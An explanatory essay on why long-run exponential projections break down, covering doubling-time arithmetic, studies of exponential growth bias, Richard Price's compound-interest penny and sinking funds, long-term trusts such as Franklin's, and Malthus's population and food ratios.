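# Why long-run exponential extrapolations break down

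## What an exponential projection assumes

An exponential projection applies the percentage growth rate from one period, unchanged, to a much longer one. People have made such projections for colonial populations, money at interest, epidemics and, more recently, the computation used to train artificial intelligence models. The projections are often close to correct over a few doublings, but over many doublings they tend to require more of whatever sustains the growth than is available. People also commonly make the opposite mistake of predicting a slowdown that does not happen.

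### The formula and the doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains a constant percentage per period, and linearly when it gains a constant amount per period. Older writers call exponential growth "geometrical" and linear growth "arithmetical". Write x0 for the starting amount, r for the growth rate and t for the time elapsed. If the gain at every moment is r times whatever is already there (in symbols, dx/dt = rx), the amount at time t is

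x(t) = x0·e^(rt)

where e is the constant 2.718. The doubling time T is the time at which x(T) = 2·x0. Dividing both sides by x0 leaves e^(rT) = 2, and taking natural logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r.

For growth of 5% a year, r is the natural logarithm of 1.05, or 0.0488, and the doubling time is 14.2 years. The rule of 72 approximates the doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage rate, which here gives 14.4 years. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski gives another shortcut, which is that ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand.

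In an exponential projection, the doubling time does not depend on the starting amount. The populations of a village and a continent both double in about 14 years if they grow at 5% a year. The formula has no term for how large the population has already become, and most of the problems with long projections come from this omission.

The table follows two quantities that both start at 100 and both gain 5 in the first year.

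| Year | Linear: 5 more each year | Exponential: 5% more each year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 150 | 163 |
| 25 | 225 | 339 |
| 50 | 350 | 1,147 |
| 100 | 600 | 13,150 |
| 200 | 1,100 | 1,729,258 |

After ten years, the gap between exponential and linear growth is small enough that errors in a census could obscure it, but after two hundred years the exponential quantity is more than 1,500 times the linear one.

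### What a straight line on a logarithmic plot shows

Exponential growth soon runs off the top of an ordinary chart, so people who work with such data usually use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples (10, 100, 1,000 and so on). Taking logarithms of the formula gives ln x(t) = ln x0 + rt, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line with slope r. A steeper line means a higher growth rate.

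The population of the United States is a good example. In *Benjamin Franklin and Exponential Growth*, the statistician Sharon Lohr plots it from 1650 to 2020 and finds that it grew exponentially from 1700 to about 1900, at about 3% a year, doubling every 23.7 years. After two centuries of such growth, a forecaster in 1900 would have had some reason to expect it to continue. But extending Lohr's fitted line to 2020 gives about 1.9 billion people, whereas that year's census counted 331 million.

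A logarithmic plot shows how fast something grew but not why, so the line itself gave no warning that the trend could break down. Benjamin Franklin did offer an explanation when he guessed in 1751 that the population of the American colonies would double every 20 to 25 years. As Lohr recounts, Franklin thought that America's almost boundless resources let colonists marry early and raise many children, whereas Europe was already full and could not add many people. His explanation includes a condition that could cease to hold, which a slope of 3% a year does not.

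A straight line on a logarithmic plot is also weak evidence of exponential growth when the points are few. Franklin printed two counts of New Jersey's population, 47,369 in 1737 and 61,403 in 1745, and asked his readers how long the province would take to double. Lohr points out that they could not have known. Any two points lie on a straight line, whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. The population would double from its 1745 level in 35 years if growth were linear and in about 21 if it were exponential.

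Early data with ordinary measurement errors may not be enough to tell an exponential curve from a logistic or hyperbolic one. A logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts out nearly exponential, reaches an inflection point where growth per period starts to fall, and then flattens towards a ceiling, the highest level the quantity can reach under the given conditions. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, remark that most or all of the familiar examples of exponential growth happen under some such ceiling, so a logistic model may suit the long run better. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity on a finite date.

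### Projection, forecast and the assumption between them

A projection is what follows from certain assumptions, whereas a forecast is what its author expects to happen. The figure of 1.9 billion Americans is a valid projection, because it follows from 3% growth sustained until 2020, but as a forecast it would have been nearly six times too high. A projection can be wrong only if its arithmetic is wrong, so people who offer one often escape blame. Readers should therefore ask whether it is also meant as a forecast.

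Using an exponential projection as a forecast assumes that the growth rate r will stay constant. This rate is the amount a quantity gains in a year divided by the quantity itself. For a population without migration, it is births per head minus deaths per head. If the population grows tenfold and r stays the same, the yearly surplus of births over deaths must also grow tenfold, and so must the food and housing that keep birth and death rates at their old levels. Similarly, if a fund earning interest grows tenfold, borrowers must want ten times as much money at the same interest rate for r to stay constant.

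An exponential projection assumes that the causes that set the growth rate stay in proportion to the growing quantity. This is a much stronger assumption than that the causes persist. A country's farmland can last forever, but if the population grows tenfold, there is only a tenth as much land per person. Some causes do keep pace with growth. A larger population has more workers to clear land and build houses, and when the growing quantity increases its own supplies in this way, the rate can hold for a long time, as it did in America for two hundred years. Whether the rate will continue to hold depends on land and labor, so it can't be determined from the growth curve alone.

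### How people misjudge compounding

Psychologists and economists have mostly studied a different failure, in which people get the projection itself wrong. They call it exponential growth bias, the tendency to treat exponential growth as linear or nearly linear when judging by intuition.

In the best-known experiment, published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of an exponential series and asked them to extend it by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by Timmers and Wagenaar, gives a typical series of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. It multiplies by about 2.7 a year, so after five more years it should reach 22,026. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants in the 1975 experiment estimated less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

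Timmers and Wagenaar use a small model to describe how people underestimate exponential growth. When the true yearly multiplier is e^b, people behave as if it were α·e^(βb), where α is a general willingness to name large numbers and β is the share of the true exponent that people take into account. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they read numbers and 0.04 when they read a graph. With α set to 1 for simplicity, someone reading numbers multiplies by 1.22 a year and projects that the series will rise from 148 to about 400 over five years. Someone reading a graph projects a rise to about 180.

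More data did not correct this error. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same curves. The students who saw seven points gave answers lower by a factor of about three than those who saw three. Showing the inverse of the quantity did help, for example square miles per person instead of population. When Timmers and Wagenaar asked students for a figure based on these falling series, about a quarter got it right.

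In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed". Even if that judgment is too harsh, five numbers do not determine a unique curve. A fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and Wagenaar and Timmers calculate that it reaches only 2,625 in the ninth year, whereas the exponential reaches about 8,100. Participants may also have doubted that anything keeps multiplying by 2.7 every year. If so, they were making a sensible forecast, but the experimenters scored it against an exponential projection. In later experiments, researchers tried to prevent such doubts by adding a condition to the question, such as "provided that the process goes on uninhibited".

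McKenzie and Liersch avoided both difficulties in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) by stating the growth rate. They asked 99 undergraduates how much a saver would have after depositing $400 a month for 40 years at 10% a year. The median answer was a little over $200,000, which was $2.2 million too low. Students who were given calculators and told to use them did no better. About 60% of that group added up the deposits and then increased the total by 10% just once. Doubts about the future can't explain such answers, so the study is cleaner evidence that people underestimate compounding even when they know the rate and know that it will last.

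The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman studied whether the error costs people money, using a 1983 national survey of American households. *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink* reproduces the survey's questions. Interviewers asked each respondent to imagine buying furniture with a list price of $1,000 and repaying the dealer in 12 monthly instalments, then to estimate the total repaid and the interest rate it implied. The most common total was $1,200, which implies a rate of about 35%, not 20%, because the buyer pays off the debt throughout the year and owes on average little more than half of the $1,000. Fewer than 1% of respondents gave a rate that matched their own total, and more than 99% of those who erred put the rate too low. The published paper, *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009), reports that more biased households borrowed more and saved less,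 even after allowing for many other differences between households.

McKenzie and Liersch object that a person may overlook the shrinking debt and still understand compounding. The objection seems decisive for this question, since the shrinking debt alone accounts for the gap between 20% and 35%. In the survey, people who misjudge interest tend to have weaker finances, but the savings experiment is better evidence of the bias itself.

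### Two opposite errors, and five checks

An example from Kucharski shows both errors. A drop of water falls inside Wembley Stadium and doubles in size every minute, filling the stadium after 46 minutes. At minute 36 the water takes up about a thousandth of the space, so a spectator judging by eye would underrate short-run compounding and see no reason to hurry. Now suppose a second spectator trusts compounding in the long run and applies the doubling formula to minute 56. The answer is about a thousand stadiums of water, but the formula doesn't account for where that water would come from.

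Correcting the first error can lead to the second. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, found that people extend linear trends accurately and with little bias, and a logarithmic plot turns an exponential into a straight line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports an experiment with 122 participants during the Covid-19 epidemic, in which predictions from logarithmic charts were closer to the target than predictions from linear charts. The target was the value of the exponential function, so a reader who extends the straight line will match it at any distance, even where the real quantity has long since departed from that line.

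Five checks, done in this order, guard against both errors. The early ones need little more than simple arithmetic, while the later ones require knowledge of the case.

1. Work the sum to its end. Carry the projection to its final date and write the result in physical units, as the eighteenth-century minister Richard Price did for a penny at compound interest.
2. Find what the growth depends on, and ask whether each of those things can grow at the same percentage rate.
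3. Date the physical limit. Knowing that a ceiling exists is of little use until one has estimated when the projection would reach it, and the date may turn out to be centuries off.
4. Compare other curves that fit the same data, the logistic and the hyperbolic among them, and see how soon their predictions separate.
5. Decide how far ahead to project, given how long the trend has lasted and how soon its causes could change.

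## Work the sum to its end: Richard Price's penny and funds left to compound

In 1772, when the British state owed about £140 million, the clergyman and life insurance mathematician Richard Price published *An Appeal to the Public, on the Subject of the National Debt*. He called for the return of a fund that Parliament had set up in 1716 to pay off the debt, and that governments had been spending on other things since 1733. To persuade readers that such a fund could clear any debt if nobody touched it, he calculated what a penny lent at 5% at the birth of Christ would have become.

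Price wrote that if the lender had always lent out the interest as well, the penny would have grown by 1772 to more than 150 million Earths of solid gold. At simple interest, which the lender collects each year but never lends out again, it would have earned seven shillings and fourpence halfpenny. Five per cent interest on a penny is a twentieth of a penny a year, which over 1,770 years comes to 88½ pence, or 7s 4½d at twelve pence to the shilling. Checking the larger sum takes four steps.

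1. Multiply the penny by 1.05 for each of 1,771 years. The result is about 3.4 × 10^37 pence.
2. Convert the pence to gold. According to Officer, in *What Was the Price of Gold Then?*, the official British price from 1717 was 934.5 pence for an ounce of coinage gold, which was eleven-twelfths pure. An ounce of pure gold therefore cost about 1,019 pence, and the penny would have bought 3.3 × 10^34 ounces.
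3. Convert the ounces to mass. At 31.1 grams each they weigh about 10^33 kilograms, some 500 times the mass of the Sun.
4. Convert the mass to volume. Gold has a density of 19,300 kilograms per cubic metre, so this much would fill 5.3 × 10^28 cubic metres, or about 49 million Earths.

Price's figure is more than three times too high, probably because he rounded the doubling time. In an earlier book, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Interest of Money*, he treated 5% interest as "nearly the same" as doubling every fourteen years. The exact doubling time is 14.2 years. Over 1,771 years, the rounded figure gives 126.5 doublings instead of 124.7, which raises the answer from 49 million Earths to about 176 million. The merchant Josiah Child had taken a similar shortcut in 1669, when he calculated that £100 at 10% would grow to £102,400 in seventy years, which is exactly ten doublings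 of seven years each. The true figure is about £79,000. Child's result was only 30% too high because the error compounded for just seventy years.

Later versions of the penny example vary even more. The Long Now Foundation quotes Price as giving 200 million Earths for 1781, while Ross, in *Sinking Funds* (1892), has him giving 300 million for 1775. The sum could only grow over time, so at least one of these figures is wrong. Brief (1979) records that by 1808 the penny had become a textbook exercise, in which readers had to extend the calculation to 1810. Price's other example is more accurate. He claimed that a shilling at 6% would have bought more gold than a sphere as wide as Saturn's orbit could hold. If we use the modern distance to Saturn, the volume of gold is within a few per cent of the sphere's.

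### What the answer depends on

An error of a factor of three hardly matters when the answer is in millions of Earths. The interest rate matters far more, so the table shows the same penny compounded over the same 1,771 years at five rates.

| Yearly rate | Value in 1772 | As pure gold at the official price |
|---:|---:|---|
| 1% | £187,000 | a cube 41 centimetres on a side |
| 2% | £7.1 trillion | a cube about 140 metres on a side |
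| 3% | £2.3 × 10^20 | a cube 44 kilometres on a side |
| 4% | £6.1 × 10^27 | about two Earths |
| 5% | £1.4 × 10^35 | about 49 million Earths |

Each extra percentage point multiplies the result by between 23 million and 38 million. An annual fee of 1% of the fund, or a tax of a fifth of the interest, would reduce the rate from 5% to 4% and the result from 49 million Earths to two. Over the two hundred years that some real funds have lasted, the same deduction leaves about 15% of the projected sum. Anyone projecting a fund that far needs to know the rate after fees and taxes to within a fraction of a percentage point.

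Hudson (2004), in *The Mathematical Economics of Compound Rates of Interest*, reports an estimate that the European economy has grown by about 0.2% a year over the past two thousand years, which is a more realistic rate for such a long period. At that rate, the penny would have been worth about 34 pence in 1772, less than half the sum Price gave for simple interest at 5%.

The calculation also leaves out the chance of losing everything, as when borrowers default or armies carry off treasuries. If the penny had a 1% chance each year of disappearing for good, its chance of surviving 1,771 years would be 0.99^1771, or about 2 in 100 million. The average outcome would still be nearly one Earth of gold per penny, because the few survivors would be worth so much, but almost every lender would end up with nothing. The average is therefore a poor guide to what any single fund will do, even when the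 arithmetic is correct.

Compounding at 5% for the whole period remains impossible even after allowing for the risk of loss. If 100 million people had each lent a penny, about two pennies would have survived, and each would have to be worth 49 million Earths made of gold. No such fortune could exist so, by contradiction, no lender can have earned 5% and reinvested all of it for the whole period.

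Working the sum to its end doesn't show when or why the rate must fail. After three hundred years at 5% the penny is worth about £9,500, which a rich man might own, and the sum would come out the same whether the trouble was war, dishonest trustees or a shortage of borrowers. Price's actual plan ran for fifty to a hundred years rather than 1,771, and 5% is possible over that shorter period. To judge his plan, one has to ask who would pay the interest.

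### Who pays the interest

A sinking fund is money that a state sets aside to reduce, or "sink", its debt. Price wanted the fund to buy back government debt and keep collecting the interest on what it bought. In his main example, a nation sets aside £200,000 a year while its debt bears 5%. The fund buys back £200,000 of debt in the first year, which earns it £10,000 in interest, so it has £210,000 to spend in the second year, £220,500 in the third, and nearly £396,000 in the fifteenth. After 86 years it has bought back £262 million. Price concluded that the nation could have borrowed £3 million in each of those years, £258 million in all, and still cleared the whole amount "at no greater expence than an annual saving" of £200,000.

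Price's multiplication is right, but he understates the expense. Eighty-six payments of £200,000 add up to only £17.2 million. Taxpayers supply the other £245 million or so as interest on debt that the state has already bought back, just as they would if outside lenders still held it. By the end of the 86 years, the fund receives about £13.3 million a year, all but £200,000 of it from this interest. Price compared the fund to a grain of corn that, sown and resown, could stock a province, but government debt, unlike corn, yields nothing until someone pays a tax. According to Ross, Price's central mistake was to regard government stock as productive property.

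Price also considered having the state spend the £10,000 of freed interest on its ordinary needs, and so borrow £10,000 less, instead of buying more old debt. He called this "barren" because the interest saved would not itself bear interest, and he put the loss to the nation over 86 years at £208 million. But a state that borrows £10,000 less this year owes £500 less interest next year, so it can then borrow a further £500 less. The savings from avoided debt therefore compound at the same rate as those from redeemed debt. Most of the £208 million arises because Price compounds the savings from redeemed debt over the full 86 years but stops after one step for avoided debt.

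The same mistake led Price to claim that a state could pay off its debts with borrowed money, even if the new loan carried a higher interest rate than the old debt. He reasoned that the state would pay only simple interest on the new loan while the fund earned compound interest.

Suppose a state owes £1,000 at 5% and raises £50 a year in taxes to pay the interest. It borrows another £100 at 5% and gives it to a fund, which buys back £100 of the old debt. Outside lenders now hold £900 of old debt and £100 of new, so the state still owes them £1,000 and still needs all of its £50 to pay them interest. It also owes the fund £5 in interest on the debt the fund holds. If the state borrows that £5, the fund buys back another £5 of old debt, and outsiders are still owed £1,000. Repeated each year, this makes the fund's holdings grow at 5% compound, and after about 47 years it has bought the entire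 original debt, but the state owes £1,000 to a new set of lenders. If the state instead raises the £5 in taxes, its debt to outsiders falls to £995, but it could have used the same taxes to pay off £5 of debt without a fund.

### Pitt's sinking fund

Britain tried Price's plan. In 1786 the prime minister, William Pitt, began giving £1 million a year to independent commissioners, who bought government stock every quarter and collected the interest on it. Following Price's advice, Pitt wanted to keep the money out of reach of any finance minister who ran short. Parliament approved without a dissenting vote. The debt at the time was about £238 million, according to figures in the economist David Ricardo's Encyclopaedia Britannica article *Funding System* (1823).

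The fund began with a real surplus. Pitt had £900,000 more revenue than he needed and raised taxes to make up the million. *The Industrial Revolution*, a history of the British economy, credits the fund with paying off about £10 million before war with France began in 1793. The surplus then disappeared, but Parliament kept and enlarged the fund, borrowing to cover the deficits. By 1813 the commissioners had bought back slightly more than the entire debt of 1786, and the chancellor of the exchequer, Nicholas Vansittart, asked Parliament to declare that debt paid off. But the total debt had already reached £480 million by 1803. The politician William Huskisson objected that Vansittart could call the old debt paid only because the country had run up a much larger new one.

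In the same year Robert Hamilton, a professor at Aberdeen, published the book that discredited the theory. He went through Price's arguments one by one and concluded that only an excess of revenue over spending can pay off debt. The way a treasury divides its loans and labels its funds does not change how much it owes.

Ricardo's article illustrates the rule with a country at war that spends £20 million a year beyond its ordinary means. The country has £1 million a year for reducing its debt, and each year it brings in new taxes worth another £1.2 million. If it borrows the full £20 million every year and lets commissioners buy back old debt, after five years it has borrowed £100 million and bought back £7.6 million. If it buys back nothing and borrows less, starting with £19 million in the first year, after five years it has borrowed £92.4 million. The taxes are the same in both cases, and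 so is the debt still owed, which Encyclopaedia Britannica gives as £92,371,844.

The fund lost the state money in wartime, because the state had to pay agents to buy stock and pay contractors a premium to take the larger loans. It also paid more interest on the new loans than on the debt they replaced. A parliamentary committee estimated in 1828 that the country had borrowed £330 million at about 5% to pay off the same amount at about 4½%, at a cost of £1,627,765 a year. Parliament abolished the fund the following year and decided that in future only actual surpluses should go towards the debt.

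Britain's debt burden fell over the nineteenth century without the bankruptcy, open or disguised, that Adam Smith had predicted for all large public debts. Duncan Needham attributes the fall to economic growth, which made the debt smaller relative to the income that had to support it.

### Marx's objection

Hamilton's rule explains why a state cannot grow rich by lending to itself, but not whether a private lender could earn compound interest from somebody else for centuries. Karl Marx took up that question in *Externalization of the Relations of Capital in the Form of Interest-Bearing Capital*, a chapter of the third volume of *Capital*. He argued that Price had treated capital as a number that increases by itself and had ignored the work that produces the increase.

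Marx gives his clearest example in a footnote. Someone who borrows £100 at 5% must find £5 at the end of each year, and even after 100 million years would still have only £100 to lend. The £5 has to come from something the money pays for. A manufacturer who makes 15% on borrowed capital can pay 5% to the lender, live on 5% and add the remaining 5% to the business. The manufacturer's capital grows at 5% only because the business earns 15%. Price assumed the 5% and never asked whether any business could go on earning 15% as capital increased.

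Marx thought it could not. In his theory, profit comes from the hours that employees work beyond those needed to produce their own wages. For capital to earn the same rate when each worker operates ten times as much machinery, those extra hours must also grow tenfold, but a day has only twenty-four hours. Few economists outside the Marxist tradition accept this theory, and better methods can make an hour of work produce more. But the footnote does not depend on the theory, because any account of compound interest has to include a borrower whose income grows as fast as the loan.

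Marx also quoted the conservative writer Adam Müller, who argued that capital never compounds for centuries because people divide it among their heirs every generation, and because greed and waste consume much of what thrift saves. Marx called this absurd, but it seems to describe family fortunes rather well. Several people have tried to prevent these losses by writing wills that forbid anyone to divide or spend the money.

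### The best case for the fund

Price's arithmetic was a poor argument for a sinking fund, but his argument about how governments behave was better. He doubted that a treasury would ever use its savings to borrow less. While the savings were small, he wrote, ministers would neglect them, and once they were large they would only encourage extravagance. A fund that no minister could touch would at least force the state to keep taxing. Even Ricardo granted the point in part, calling the fund "useful as an engine of taxation". He thought the public would accept £1.2 million in new taxes more readily for a loan of £20 million, half of it taken up by the fund's own commissioners, than for a plain loan of £10 million, although the two were equivalent.

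A sinking fund may also help a government by giving lenders confidence. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes the journalist William Cobbett, a fierce opponent of the fund, who conceded that it had given people new faith in government stock and so made borrowing easier. *Sinking funds as credible commitments* (1999) treats the American funds similarly. The treasury secretary Alexander Hamilton began the first of them in 1790 to strengthen public credit by committing the government to redeem its debt. If lenders believe such a promise, they may accept a lower rate of interest, which is a real saving that does not depend on compounding.

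Both benefits depend on governments leaving the fund alone, and the British record is bad. The law of 1716 reserved the earlier fund for the debt and for "no other use, intent or purpose whatever". The government took £500,000 from it in 1733 and £1.2 million in 1734, and in 1735 it spent the income before it had arrived. Vansittart's change of 1813 took more than £7 million a year out of Pitt's fund, while Ricardo calculated that Pitt's own terms would have released about £20,000.

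Price had calculated the cost of such interruptions. If the government took the income of his £200,000 fund every other year, the fund would pay off £28 million in 86 years instead of £262 million. It would compound for only 43 of those years and lose nearly nine-tenths of the final sum. Price used this to argue that the money should never be touched, but it also gives anyone judging a projection a reason to ask how often people are likely to touch it.

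### Funds that people left to compound

Benjamin Franklin was more careful than Price about who would pay. He died in 1790 and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent at 5% to married craftsmen under twenty-five who had finished their apprenticeships. The terms, printed in Vierling's *The Franklin Trust*, also required at least two respectable citizens to vouch for each borrower's character and guarantee the loan. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century.

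At a steady 5%, each fund would have held about £4.1 million at the end of the second century, or roughly $18.6 million by Lohr's conversion. When the trusts closed in 1990, Philadelphia's held $2 million and Boston's $4.4 million. One reason for the shortfall is that fewer craftsmen wanted the loans than Franklin had expected, so the money could not all earn 5% as he had planned. There were also disputes and lawsuits over how to use the money.

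A small drop in the rate is enough to produce a shortfall this large. If a fund had met Franklin's 5% target for the first hundred years and then earned 3.5% for the second hundred, it would have finished with about 24% of the projected sum, the share Boston ended up with. A rate of 2.7% in the second century would have left it with Philadelphia's 11%. The funds were still a success by most standards. They comfortably outpaced inflation, according to Now I Know's *Franklin's Interest*. Philadelphia spent its money on scholarships, and Boston gave its money to a technical college.

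In the terms used earlier, Franklin offered the £131,000 as a projection, not a forecast. He gave it as the result if the plan went ahead "without interruption for one hundred Years", and added that he had perhaps flattered himself in thinking it would.

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his estate to accumulate until every heir then living had died, when the fortune would pass to their descendants. Hudson puts the estate at £600,000 and the expected result at £19 million. That is about thirty-two times as much, or five doublings, which would take 71 years at 5%. This growth was physically possible, and Britain had plenty of borrowers who could pay 5%. But his family went to court, and the litigation lasted until 1859. Sixty-two years at 5% would have multiplied the estate by about twenty, but legal costs consumed so much that the heirs received little more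 than Thellusson had left.

The will also alarmed the government. Hudson reports an official calculation that, at 4% compound interest, the trust would own the entire public debt within a century. This repeated Price's error, this time as a warning, and nobody seems to have worked the sum to its end. At 4%, £600,000 grows to about £30 million in a hundred years, far less than the debt, which stood at £480 million by 1803. Parliament nevertheless passed the Accumulations Act of 1800, which generally limited such trusts to 21 years. At 5%, a fund can grow to about 2.8 times its original size in that time.

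American law gave people more freedom to try such trusts. In the 1930s the New York lawyer Jonathan Holdeen set up a trust for Hartwick College that would not pay out until 2936. Avoision's *Methuselah Trusts, Compound Interest, and the Silent Legacy of Jonathan Holdeen* (2011) describes it as one of a group of trusts intended to earn interest over extraordinarily long periods. In 1961 the *New York Times* warned that the accumulated interest "could ultimately shatter the nation's financial structure". Courts may not allow such a trust to run its full term. Now I Know notes that a judge might rule a longer version of Franklin's plan illegal.

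Whether the newspaper's fear was justified also depended on how fast the economy would grow. Marginal Revolution's *The magic of compound interest?* (2011) points out that the Hartwick trust could be enormous by the twenty-ninth century and still be small beside the economy of that time. If a fund grows at a continuous rate r and national income at a rate g, the ratio of fund to income after t years is proportional to e^((r − g)t). When the two rates are equal, the ratio stays constant, however large the fund becomes. When the fund grows by 5% a year and income by 3%, the ratio increases by a factor of about 225 million in a thousand years.

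That larger figure faces the same limit as Price's penny, because the interest has to come out of somebody's income. At 5%, interest on a fund twenty times national income would take all of that income. Marginal Revolution adds that savers may earn a high return for a long time because catastrophe is likely, since lenders want more interest when they may lose everything. A projection that keeps the high rate but leaves out that risk includes the lender's compensation for possible losses without the losses themselves. Long before any fund approached twenty years of national income, a legislature would have strong reason to tax it or break it up. The British Parliament acted against trusts like Thellusson's when his was worth £600,000.

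## Find what the growth depends on: Malthus's two ratios

Price's penny could keep growing at 5% only if some borrower's income grew at 5% too. Other exponential projections also depend on something else growing, and the second check is to find out what. The English clergyman and economist Thomas Robert Malthus did this for population in 1798, when he asked what people would eat if their numbers kept doubling. Many readers have since accused him of making a bad exponential forecast himself.

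### The argument of 1798

Malthus's rule in *An Essay on The Principle of Population* (1798) is that population "when unchecked" doubles every 25 years, or grows about 2.8% a year. He then asks how fast Britain could increase its food. He allows that farmers might double their produce in the first 25 years with the best possible policy. He thinks a second doubling in the next 25 would contradict everything known about land, so he allows at most an increase of the same amount in that period and each later one. He starts with seven million people and just enough food for them.

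| Years elapsed | Population if unchecked (millions) | People the food could support (millions) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

In Malthus's calculation, 77 million people would have nothing to eat after a century. To exclude emigration, he repeats the calculation for the whole earth. The ratio of population to food would be 512 to 10 after 225 years and 4,096 to 13 after 300.

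The two columns agree for the first 25 years and then separate, because adding the same amount of food each period produces a smaller percentage increase each time. Food grows by 100% in the first period and 50% in the second. By the ninth it grows by 11%, or about 0.4% a year, while population is still growing at 2.8% a year. Malthus's argument depends only on the premise that food cannot go on growing by 2.8% a year. The additions could get larger, with food growing as the square numbers do (1, 4, 9, 16), and population would still overtake it within 150 years. Food could also grow without limit, and Malthus says that the earth's produce may "increase for ever and be greater than any assignable quantity".

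### Where the two ratios came from

Malthus based the first ratio on evidence from the United States, where food was plentiful and people married young. Many of his American figures came from Price, who had collected them for his work on annuities, and later editions of the essay open with Benjamin Franklin. *The Early History of Demography before Malthus* traces the idea to the English judge Matthew Hale, some 130 years before Malthus, and adds that Adam Smith had used the same American figures in 1776.

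In *Observations Concerning the Increase of Mankind, Peopling of Countries, etc* (1751), Franklin warned that tables drawn up in fully settled countries would not suit new ones, and he calculated a doubling time for the colonies. American Heritage's *Brave New Crowded World* reprints the calculation. Franklin estimated that each American marriage produced eight births, that half the children survived, and that people married at about twenty. He concluded that the colonial population must double at least every twenty years. That is too fast, because a couple who marry at twenty have their eight children over the next two decades, at an average age nearer thirty. On his assumptions, a doubling takes nearer thirty years.

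Franklin used a more cautious doubling time of 25 years for his prediction. He wrote that a million English colonists would grow to outnumber the people of England in another century. They did, if all white Americans count as their successors. In 1850 there were 19.6 million white Americans and about 18 million people in England and Wales. But according to *Causes and consequences of population growth*, Franklin very likely underestimated immigration when he traced his million colonists to barely 80,000 arrivals. Lohr notes that he also left Native American and Black people out of his count.

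Immigration matters to the argument because Malthus claimed in later editions that the 25-year doubling came "from procreation only". He thought the figure conservative and cited faster ones, including a 15-year doubling among settlers in the American back country. He also cited the mathematician Leonhard Euler's calculation of 12.8 years for a population in which one person in 36 dies each year and three are born for every death. Euler's arithmetic is right, since such a population grows by 2/36, or 5.6%, a year. But it would need 83 births a year per thousand people, and even very fertile populations rarely exceed 55. A 25-year doubling is more realistic. Kenya's population grew by nearly 4% a year around 1980, fast enough to double in under twenty years.

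Malthus had no measurements for the second ratio. He guessed the largest increase that he thought "the most enthusiastic speculator" could suppose for British farming, and applied the same rule to the whole earth. He called the rule "certainly far beyond the truth". His population figure of seven million was also a guess, and a low one if he meant the whole island. The first census, three years later, found about 10.5 million people in Great Britain.

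### How the checks work

Population cannot outgrow its food supply for long, so something must hold it back. Malthus called anything that raises deaths, such as hunger or disease, a positive check, and anything that lowers births a preventive check. His main preventive check was foresight. A man delays marriage because he worries that he will have to work harder, sink in rank, or see his children in rags. Malthus thought this delay nearly always led to "vice", by which he mainly meant sex outside marriage. In the second edition he accepted that people might delay marriage and stay chaste, and called this moral restraint.

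The checks work through wages and prices. Suppose a country has food for seven million people and the population rises to eight million. Each person's share shrinks, food prices rise, and the extra laborers drive wages down. Poor people put off marrying, so the population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labor encourages farmers to hire more workers, plough new land and manure existing fields, until there is again enough food for everyone. Then people marry earlier and the cycle restarts.

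Economists now write this as a small model. Let y be income per head, N population, L land and A the quality of farming technique. With a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less than the last, which the usual formula expresses as

y = A·(L/N)^a, with a between 0 and 1.

Population grows when y is above some level y\*, at which births equal deaths, and shrinks when y is below it. It therefore settles at

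N\* = L·(A/y\*)^(1/a).

If a is one half and technique improves by 10%, income rises by 10% at first. People then have more surviving children, and the population grows until it is 21% larger and income is back at y\*. In this model, better farming increases the population but doesn't make people richer in the long run. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst later described the slowing of population growth with a formula, the logistic curve.

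### Whether Malthus made a forecast

Malthus's text does not support the claim that he predicted runaway population growth, although critics commonly say that he predicted it, followed by mass starvation, and that neither came. He says that no country has ever left population to grow "with perfect freedom", and his 112 million Britons could never have existed, because 77 million of them would have had no food. In the terms used earlier, the 512 is a projection, and he made it to show that its assumption must fail. Price had done the same kind of calculation to recommend a fund, but Malthus better understood that an absurd answer implies a faulty assumption.

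Malthus expected the checks on population to operate all the time, as he believed they always had, and he did not predict a famine at a particular date. The biologist Paul Ehrlich did in *The Population Bomb* (1968), where he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. His forecast was wrong.

This defense covers only the geometrical ratio. Malthus also made claims about the real future without the condition "when unchecked". He held that population "does invariably increase where there are the means of subsistence", that much of mankind would live in almost unbroken misery however people arranged their society, and that food could not grow faster than his arithmetical ratio. These claims are effectively forecasts, and events have contradicted them. Critics seem to be right that he failed, but they usually fault the geometrical ratio instead of the arithmetical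 one.

### Economies before 1800

Malthus's model fits the centuries before he wrote rather well. It predicts that by 1500, regions with more fertile land or better technology would have had denser populations but not higher incomes. Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor tested this in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011). Technology that far back is hard to measure, and dense populations may themselves invent more, so Ashraf and Galor used the date at which each region took up farming, thousands of years earlier, as a proxy for its level of technology. They also used the number of wild plants and animals that people could domesticate there, which later populations could not have influenced. Productive land and an early start in farming were both associated with much denser populations in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Neither had a clear effect on income per head.

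The finding on density is more secure than the one on income. The income figures cover only about thirty countries, and historians set many of them near bare subsistence because they lacked better evidence. The lack of income differences between countries may therefore partly result from how historians made the estimates.

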